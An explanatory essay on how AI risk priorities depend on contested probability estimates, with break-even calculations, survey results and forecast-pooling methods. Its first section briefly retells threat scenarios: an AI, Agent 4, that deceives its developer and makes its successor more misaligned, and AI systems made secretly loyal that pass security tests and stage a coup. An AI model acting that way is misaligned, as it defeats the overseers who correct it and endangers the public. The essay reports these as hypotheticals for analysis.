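# How far AI risk priorities depend on contested probability estimates

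## The three risks and how a break-even probability is found

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the programming, analysis and planning that used to require skilled people. Many researchers believe that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how it would happen and how likely it is, and for some dangers their published probabilities differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Governments, companies and charitable funders still have to decide what to guard against first. Only some of those decisions depend on whose estimate is right, and a short calculation can usually identify them.

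### Misalignment, misuse and concentration of power

Misalignment risk is the chance that AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend cause a catastrophe or take control. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) retells an example from AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. A company has each of its AI models help build and align the next one (aligning a model means getting it to pursue the goals its developers want). The models grow more powerful and perhaps less trustworthy, until one of them, Agent 4, is badly misaligned. It deceives the company and makes sure that its successor, Agent 5, is even more misaligned, though nobody at the company wanted this. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general outcome loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear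 path to regaining it.

Misuse risk is the chance that people use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In these cases the AI does what its user asks. A terrorist group might be able to buy the equipment and materials for making a dangerous virus but lack the expertise, which an AI model could then supply. Biology is a particular worry because, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out, lack of knowledge may be the main obstacle for would-be attackers, whereas nuclear weapons also need materials that are very hard to get. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

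Concentration risk is the chance that a person or small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check or remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes one route. The chief executive of a leading AI company replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation makes its successors loyal in the same way. Eventually the armed forces buy robots that run on these systems. The robots pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, but an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check.

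Other authors divide the risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts them by who or what bears the main responsibility, and it puts concentration of power among "systemic" risks, which no single actor intends. That fits a slow drift of wealth and influence towards a few companies, but the chief executive's coup would count as misuse on the same test. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, separates misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power. This separation is useful in practice because the two call for different measures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups dangers by the measures that would reduce them, and terrorism and coups belong apart on that test, because keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists generally means that fewer people have it, while preventing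 a coup generally means that more people do.

The categories can also overlap. A coup leader might rely on AI systems whose misalignment nobody has noticed, and Forethought considers a case where the coup succeeds for a while and the systems then take power for themselves.

### How lowering one risk can raise another

The question of who gets access creates many trade-offs. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* places policies on an axis from control to distribution. Worries about misuse are a reason for control, such as limiting the strongest models to trusted parties, while worries about concentration of power are a reason for wide distribution and more transparency. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that restricting access for that reason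 leaves a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier.

Work on misalignment can have side effects too. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to anyone who gives them, including people who want to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that do not are possible in principle. Amodei adds that a democracy that takes its time to build AI safely may fall behind an authoritarian rival, and that the AI tools it needs against that rival could later serve a tyrant at home. He also writes that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

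None of this shows that any particular measure is a mistake. Forethought, for instance, advises governments to avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The advice is reasonable, but governments can't follow it without some idea of how much the merger would reduce those other risks and how much it would increase the risk of a coup.

### Four inputs that are easy to confuse

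A comparison of that kind requires four inputs: the probability of each catastrophe, how bad it would be, how much the action changes the risk, and the action's other drawbacks and benefits. Public argument tends to reduce these to P(doom), which covers at most the first. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability someone assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

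These probabilities are judgments, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to measure a frequency. Bengio and colleagues explain that much of the evidence on future risks comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Such evidence can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are right in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it does not by itself establish a probability of extinction, so a person has to estimate one.

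Catastrophes vary in severity. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when the event would affect roughly 10% of the world's population and civilisation could still recover, and existential when civilisation could not recover. A 5% chance of a catastrophic event is therefore a smaller problem than a 5% chance of an existential one.

It is harder to say whether a permanent takeover by AI would be worse than one by a human dictator. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought, leans towards the view that the human would be worse. Davidson argues that developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, while a person willing to seize the world is more likely than most to be vengeful or sadistic. He acknowledges that the main difficulty with this view is that an AI takeover would itself be evidence that the training had failed. A participant in the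 LessWrong discussion of the piece recalled that several people there had considered the question earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. Nobody has observed either outcome, so severity is about as contestable as probability.

Effect size is how much an action raises or lowers a given risk, as distinct from how large the risk is. An enormous risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to spend money on reducing it. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, makes the distinction explicit. In his model the best level of spending, as a ratio to what people consume, is the product of three numbers:

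- the effectiveness of spending, which he puts at no less than 0.01 (people spend 1% more and the risk falls by 0.01% of itself);
- the size of the risk, for which he takes 1%;
- the value of the rest of a person's life, about 180 times a year's consumption.

Multiplying the risk by the effectiveness of spending gives 1.8%. Someone who thinks the risk is ten times larger but spending is a tenth as effective also gets 1.8%, so a disagreement about the risk alone may not change the budget. When Jones varies the inputs over wide ranges, spending isn't worth the cost mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

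An action also has good and bad effects beyond the risks it targets, such as money spent, lost growth, and medicines that arrive later or sooner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose usual harms include inequality. Someone can accept that claim and still favour the measures if the probability of uncontrollable AI is above some threshold, which can be calculated.

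### The break-even rule

Medicine has a well-established way of finding it. A doctor who sees a patient with a sore throat, to take the example in *How do physicians decide to treat*, may have to decide about antibiotics before knowing whether the patient has a streptococcal infection. The classic model of such decisions, by Pauker and Kassirer, starts from a question that *The threshold model revisited* restates: at what probability of disease are treating and not treating equally good? Let p be the probability of infection, B the benefit of treating an infected patient and H the harm of treating an uninfected one. Treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and these are equal when

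p / (1 − p) = H / B

The left-hand side is the odds of infection, which is the probability that the patient is infected divided by the probability that the patient is not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 50% is even odds, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of infection exceeds 10%. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small (1% is odds of 1 to 99) but very different near certainty, where going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by eleven. This difference matters later, when forecasts are averaged.

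The 10% in this example is a break-even probability, meaning the probability at which two options are equally good. One option is better above it, and the other is better below it.

With AI policies the harm on the other side is often a second catastrophe that has a probability of its own. Let M be misalignment risk and C concentration risk, and let Lm and Lc be the losses if the corresponding catastrophe happens. If nobody acts, the expected loss is

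M × Lm + C × Lc

Now take an action that cuts M by a fraction r and raises C by a fraction k. The expected loss becomes

(1 − r) × M × Lm + (1 + k) × C × Lc

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves r × M × Lm − k × C × Lc. If the action has no other costs or benefits, it is therefore worth taking when

r × M × Lm > k × C × Lc

In words, the expected loss that the action removes has to exceed the expected loss that it adds. Rearranged, the choice changes where M / C = (k × Lc) / (r × Lm). (The sums treat the two losses as if they simply added up, which overstates the total if one catastrophe would forestall the other. The error is small as long as both probabilities are.)

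Suppose a policy would cut misalignment risk by 20% (r = 0.2) and raise concentration risk by 50% (k = 0.5). If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the break-even ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the policy is worth having only for someone who thinks misalignment is more than 2.5 times as likely as concentration. If concentration is half as bad as misalignment, the ratio falls to 1.25. If it is twice as bad, the ratio rises to 5. Davidson leans towards the view that concentration is worse. The table holds concentration risk at 4% and varies misalignment risk.

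| Misalignment risk (M) | M / C | Misalignment risk removed | Concentration risk added | Equal losses | Concentration half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4 points | 2 points | Act | Act |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2 points | 2 points | Break-even | Act |
| 6% | 1.5 | 1.2 points | 2 points | Do not act | Act |
| 4% | 1 | 0.8 points | 2 points | Do not act | Do not act |

In this simple form, the decision depends only on the ratio of the two risks. Someone who puts misalignment at 20% and concentration at 4% reaches the same decision as someone who puts them at 0.2% and 0.04%. But the absolute level of risk can matter when the policy has other harms that do not depend on these risks. Suppose it also slows medical progress, and that this is as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The policy removes a net 2 points of risk on the higher estimates, which outweighs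 that harm, but only 0.02 points on the lower ones, which does not.

The result also depends on the rule's assumption that the policy multiplies concentration risk by 1.5, whatever that risk was before. The policy might instead create a new opportunity for a coup and add 2 percentage points regardless of the initial risk. With r still at 20% and equal losses, it would then break even at a misalignment risk of 10%, and the estimate of C would no longer affect the decision.

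### What it means for a conclusion to be sensitive

A conclusion is sensitive to an estimate when the break-even point lies inside the range of values that informed people hold for that estimate. If the break-even point lies outside the range, the conclusion is insensitive, however wide the range is. Medical statisticians use much the same test. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) takes a treatment recommendation based on many combined trials and examines how large the bias in the evidence would have to be to change it. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* later applied the method to household accidents. It counts a recommendation as robust to an uncertain estimate if the whole uncertainty interval falls within the limits where the decision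 stays the same.

The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The invented policy has a break-even ratio of 2.5, so if informed people put M / C anywhere from 3 to 300, all of them should support it despite differing by a factor of a hundred. If their values ranged only from 2 to 3, which is close agreement by the standards of this field, they would still split over what to do. They would lose less from a wrong choice, though, because the two options are almost equally good near the break-even point.

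The same test applies to the other inputs. Suppose everyone agreed that misalignment risk is 15%, that concentration risk is 4%, that the two losses are equal, and that the policy would cut misalignment risk by 20%. The policy would then remove 3 percentage points of misalignment risk, and it would break even if it raised concentration risk by 75%, from 4% to 7%. If informed guesses about that increase ranged from 50% to 100%, the decision would be sensitive to the effect size, and further agreement about how likely the catastrophes are would not settle it.

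## Which AI risk experts rank first

Applying this test to a real decision requires knowing the range of values informed people assign to each risk. Several recent surveys offer evidence, although their questions rarely cover misalignment, misuse and concentration of power in the same terms. In the survey that comes closest, misuse ranks first, concentration of power second and misalignment third. Only a few percentage points separate them, and small changes to the definition of a catastrophe are enough to reverse the order.

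### A near-tie in the Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable but less measurable damage, such as a global collapse of democracy.

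The experts answered once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new protections against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the categories closest to the three risks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Category | Experts in this field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
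|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

The intervals, which show how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of experts, overlap heavily. Weapons and cyberattacks lead power centralization by 3 points. If no expert had rated both risks, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points. Some did rate both, which probably narrows the margin, but it would have to shrink by two-thirds to be as small as the lead.

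Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the table partly compares different groups of specialists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own field. In another question, which avoids this problem, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and misalignment did not reach the top five.

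The second scenario gives some indication of how much mitigation would reduce each risk. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic mitigations would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points and the risk from misalignment by 8, and their figures imply a cut of 7 for power centralization. Ranking the risks by these reductions moves misalignment from third place to second. Misalignment also has the largest proportional reduction, about 47%, compared with 43% for weapons and 39% for power centralization. One expert thought that concentration of power would persist because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

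This is weak evidence, however. The scenario did not specify any policies, so experts may have imagined different ones, and nobody asked them what the policies would cost.

### Overlapping categories and unequal harms

Dangerous capabilities, the category at the top of the table, covers AI systems that can deceive people, help design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from malicious users, misaligned systems or a malfunction. So it does not correspond to any one of the three risks. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

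Whether misuse ranks above misalignment depends on how one divides this shared category between them. Misuse risk could be as high as 42.5% if malicious users caused every catastrophe in the category and none of those catastrophes also fell under weapons and cyberattacks. Misalignment risk could be as high as 38.5% if misaligned systems caused every catastrophe in the category and none also fell under misalignment. Neither extreme is plausible, but the study gives no basis for choosing a point in between.

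Power centralization is also a poor match, because the definition experts read was broad. It described power and resources gathering in the hands of those who control AI, increasing inequality as a result. Concentration risk is much narrower, covering only one person or small group gaining power that others cannot check, so 18% may be too high for it. The figure may also be too low, because the study's scale puts an authoritarian takeover one level below catastrophic unless it is global or locked in. A coup in a single large democracy might not count as catastrophic.

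The harms within the top level also differ enormously. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, when several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count the same as a pandemic that killed a million people. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold for the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

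Saeri and colleagues concede that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If one ranks risks by probability times severity, power centralization overtakes weapons and cyberattacks once its catastrophes are on average 1.17 times as bad (21.0 divided by 18.0), and misalignment overtakes them at about 1.24 times. Reasonable people could disagree about severity by a factor of ten, so a reader who accepts every probability in the table could still put any of the three risks first.

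### How the threshold and the horizon change the order

A survey with a much higher threshold produces much lower numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who make monthly forecasts about AI. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts answered questions about catastrophes in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

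| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the panel's figure for 2030 is about a twentieth of the Delphi study's figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap presumably exists because the panel's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths and the Delphi study's is one million, but that difference cannot explain all of it. The panel also forecast a far smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%, which is lower than the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count.

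Several differences between the surveys could explain this. The Delphi participants also counted damage to democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can pull up, while the panel's results are medians. The Delphi participants were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered. Whatever the explanation, it would be a mistake to take one risk's probability from one survey and another risk's from the other.

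In the panel's forecasts, nine-tenths of the risk up to 2100 comes after 2030 if progress is rapid, so a five-year horizon leaves most of it out. The question does not divide that later risk between misaligned systems and malicious users, so we can't tell from the forecasts which would rank first over the century.

In an older exercise, changing the threshold and the time horizon reversed a ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on resolved questions. The rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. Hadshar's summary of the AI results gives the superforecasters' medians, with extinction defined to include a fall in the human population below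 5,000.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

Whether superforecasters rank AI or nuclear weapons as the greater danger depends on the outcome and the date. They consider nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill over 10% of humanity at every date, though the gap shrinks from a factor of 50 to less than 2. For extinction, they consider nuclear weapons ten times as likely a cause as AI by 2030, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons by 2100.

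The ranking of the three AI risks could also change with the time horizon and the threshold for harm. People can already misuse AI models, so misuse ranks higher over a short horizon. A takeover by misaligned AI would probably require more capable systems and might be impossible to recover from, so misalignment ranks higher when the horizon is long and the threshold is high.

Estimates also vary with the choice of forecasters. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and extinction at 3%, well above the superforecasters' figures. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group concerned about AI risk gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%.

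### Comparing mass death with lasting tyranny

The LEAP panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are already authoritarian on the index the question uses, and the other eight are democracies such as the United States, India and Germany. The median expert expected little change overall but, assuming rapid AI progress, gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three would.

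Under the same scenario, the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 5%. If both figures are accurate, the loss of two large democracies is five times as likely, even though its estimate covers ten fewer years. Anyone who considers that loss more than a fifth as bad as the mass death would therefore put preventing it first. Many people would not consider it that bad, since democracies have fallen and recovered before, but others fear that a dictatorship equipped with AI would never fall.

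However, the two forecasts are not directly comparable, because some democracies might become authoritarian without AI's help and the index does not measure whether anyone has gained permanent power. The 25% is better understood as a warning about conditions in which concentration of power becomes more likely.

Published probabilities for an AI-enabled coup are rare. Tom Davidson of Forethought gave one for the United States in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He said 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave about the same probability for a takeover by AI. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives his 10% estimate for AI-enabled coups a 30-year horizon.

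Davidson thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their leaders will face few effective checks, and that some of those leaders will want more influence. He considers two further steps less likely. Someone would have to attempt something egregious, such as giving AI systems a secret loyalty, and the attempt would have to work. He suggests that each step might have a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both, and less after accounting for uncertainty about the earlier conditions. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, because a head of government could carry out the coup instead.

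The result is very sensitive to the probabilities of the two uncertain steps. At 30% each, their combined probability is 9%, and at 50% each, it is 25%. But the comparison with misalignment may be more reliable than either risk estimate, because a listener who thinks Davidson is too pessimistic about AI in general could lower both estimates and leave their ratio near 1.

The Delphi averages for misalignment and power centralization are also nearly equal. The hypothetical policy in the previous section cut misalignment risk by a fifth and raised concentration risk by half. If the two risks are equally likely, the policy is worth having only for someone who thinks concentration is less than 0.4 times as bad as misalignment. Davidson, who leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, should reject it.

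### Where experts would put more resources

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit for their field. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question did not distinguish misaligned AI from people who use AI to take over. Some respondents pointed out that "disempowerment" was ambiguous and could include a future that humans had chosen and that kept their values.

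The respondents did distinguish between the two kinds of takeover when they considered resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer was +0.78 for work on human takeover using AI, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more of it. The average for work on misaligned takeover was −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and the slight overall preference for less came almost entirely from those who expected it to take longer.

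The question was about the next unit of effort, so the answers don't rank the risks themselves. Someone can believe that misalignment is the larger danger and still want the next dollar to go to preventing human takeover, because far fewer people work on it. The wording was also unclear. One reader suspected that some respondents wanted more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget in which more for one cause meant less for another.

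The same reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of views, circulated memos by influential figures about human takeover, and then presented the poll as the opinion of leaders in the field. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This weakens the charge that the memos changed people's minds but does not affect the complaint about invitations, so the survey is best treated as evidence about one influential community.

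Participants in the 2022 tournament also did not set priorities by probability alone. When Hadshar's colleagues asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Yet the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters divided $50 billion among these risks in an imagined world with no existing spending on them, and gave nuclear weapons the most. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded in the real world.

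The wider group of researchers who build or study AI has different worries. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and asked in an open question what worried them most. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, ahead of alignment and control at 4.0% and power concentration at 3.9%. Only 3% named existential risk. Misuse also leads in the Delphi study, but the survey question set no threshold of harm, so a worry about scams would count the same as one about engineered viruses.

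### What the forecasters' record shows

One way to choose between conflicting forecasts is to compare the forecasters' past accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

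These errors are relevant to the risk estimates. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If they underestimated the speed of progress, then by their own reasoning they probably underestimated the danger too. The errors are also a reason to give the LEAP panel's rapid scenario more weight than a forecaster would have given it in 2022.

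The resolved questions do not establish that the AI experts are right about risk. Across all of them, including those on subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

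Faster AI progress does not settle which AI risk should rank first. In the LEAP survey, forecasts for mass death, authoritarian government and losses from cybercrime were all higher under faster progress. Adjusting for speed would therefore raise the estimated risks of misalignment, misuse and concentration of power together, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

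Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past trips, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Neither method works for an AI takeover, so a policymaker who sees an estimate of "10%" may not realize that it is a hunch.

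O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers in surveys to predict catastrophes treats the researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that the resulting figures hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science.

The surveys themselves give this objection considerable support. Saeri and colleagues say their averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Small differences in wording can also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the LEAP panel after a reader found an error in how it had framed a survey question, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

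The objection need not apply to all forecasting. Narayanan co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper, which aims to collect precise forecasts that events can prove wrong. Researchers can score a forecast about a mathematics contest within a few years and learn which forecasters to trust, but they can't score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for the result to be useful.

Defenders of estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number still have to make the judgment. Saeri and colleagues cite a risk-management framework in which NIST, the US standards agency, notes that organisations have to triage because their resources are limited. A funder who splits a budget equally among the three risks, on the grounds that nobody knows the probabilities, is acting as if the last dollar does equal good in each. If a government considers misalignment and concentration equally bad and accepts the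 invented policy's estimated effects, then by rejecting the policy it is acting as if misalignment is less than 2.5 times as likely as concentration.

This reply correctly shows that any decision implies a view about the relative size of the risks. But that view can be very rough, and the reply gives no reason to base it on a survey average. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when a decision is sensitive to the estimates, because the choice then depends on differences between numbers that nobody can justify precisely.

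## How combining forecasts changes the ranking

The kind of average that survey organisers report can also change which risk ranks first, even when the forecasts are identical. The surveys above use the mean and the median, but many forecasters recommend a third option, the geometric mean of odds.

### Three rules and a reversal

Suppose n people give probabilities p1, p2, …, pn for the same event. The arithmetic mean is the plain average:

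(p1 + p2 + … + pn) / n

The median is the middle forecast when all of them stand in order, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even. For the geometric mean of odds, one turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

O = (o1 × o2 × … × on)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then O / (1 + O), where O is the pooled odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from AI models, calls the same rule the log-odds mean, because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

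A worried group and a sceptical group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 0.12%. This example treats those figures as estimates of misalignment risk and uses invented estimates for concentration risk, 4% from the worried group and 2% from the sceptical group. The odds for misalignment are 0.25 and 0.0012. Their product is 0.0003, so their geometric mean is 0.0173, which corresponds to a pooled probability of 1.7%.

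| | Worried camp | Sceptical camp | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Concentration | 4% | 2% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Misalignment / concentration | | | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Misalignment ranks first when the forecasts are combined using the arithmetic mean, but concentration ranks first when the same forecasts are combined using the geometric mean. The hypothetical policy from the first section, which has a break-even ratio of 2.5, is worth having under the arithmetic mean but harmful under the geometric mean.

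The effect of switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean depends on the gap between the camps' estimates. When two small probabilities differ by a factor of R, the arithmetic mean is about (R + 1) / (2√R) times the geometric mean. That ratio is 1.06 when R is 2, about 5 when R is 100, and about 16 when R is 1,000. The camps differ by a factor of 2 on concentration and 167 on misalignment, so the switch hardly changes the combined estimate for concentration but cuts the one for misalignment to about a sixth.

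The reversal also depends on the sceptics' exact forecast. If they had said 0.34% instead of 0.12%, the two risks would tie on the geometric mean. Their forecast hardly affects the arithmetic mean, which would still be 10% for misalignment if they had said zero.

With one forecast from each camp, the median equals the arithmetic mean. In a larger group, replacing one respondent can change the median sharply. If six worried people and five sceptics answer, the medians are 20% for misalignment and 4% for concentration. If a sceptic replaces one of the six worried people, the medians fall to 0.12% and 2%. When opinion splits into two clusters like this, a survey's median depends mostly on whom the organisers invited.

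### Why the forecasters disagree

The right rule for combining forecasts depends on where they come from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies. In the paper's example, someone asks a question about "Cambridge", and the answer is yes with probability 30% if they mean the English city and 80% if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%. Similarly, if one of the two camps has roughly the right picture of AI and each is equally likely to be right, misalignment risk is 10%.

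No average correctly combines forecasts that rest on separate pieces of evidence. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it and end at 25%. Each finding divides the odds by three, so someone who knows both should divide them by nine and arrive at 10%. If the experts had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. All three averages give 25% in both cases.

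It is harder to find a situation that calls for the geometric mean of odds. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that advocates of this method consider it the standard for independent, well-calibrated judgments. But Tammet and colleagues show that under those assumptions, with a shared starting point, one should multiply the odds without taking the root, then correct for counting the starting point twice. In their analysis, the geometric mean is exactly right for forecasters who overreact in a particular way, reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1. It is also right when the forecasters repeat the same evidence, but well-calibrated forecasters would then agree, and any average would give the same result.

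The geometric mean may still be a sensible compromise. In simulations where multiplying was correct, the geometric mean lost less accuracy than the arithmetic mean did. It lost almost none where the arithmetic mean was correct. However, the forecasts in the first of these simulations were all between 5% and 95%, where the rules differ much less than they do at 0.12%.

Camps that have read most of the same arguments about AI have little independent evidence, so multiplying their odds would count the shared evidence twice. Their disagreement seems to be more about which view of the future is right, and that favours taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

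After taking the geometric mean, some forecasters raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one, a practice called extremizing. This compensates for forecasters being too cautious because each knows only part of the evidence. With a power of 1.5, misalignment in the example falls from 1.7% to 0.23% and concentration from 2.8% to 0.50%. The order can't change, because both risks go through the same formula, but the ratio of misalignment to concentration drops from 0.6 to 0.46, which would matter for a policy with a break-even ratio of 0.5.

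Extremizing did well in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 brought no clear gain on the forecasting site Metaculus, but a power of 1.5 helped on recent questions. One analyst objected that some power will always look good in hindsight, and that Metaculus forecasters were much too cautious before 2020 but only slightly too cautious afterwards. Nobody can check whether people forecasting human extinction are too cautious or too bold.

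### How much weight a near-zero forecast deserves

Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider lowers that estimate to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this sensitivity as an advantage of the geometric method, which it calls logarithmic pooling, and suggests that it may explain why the method usually does better on real data.

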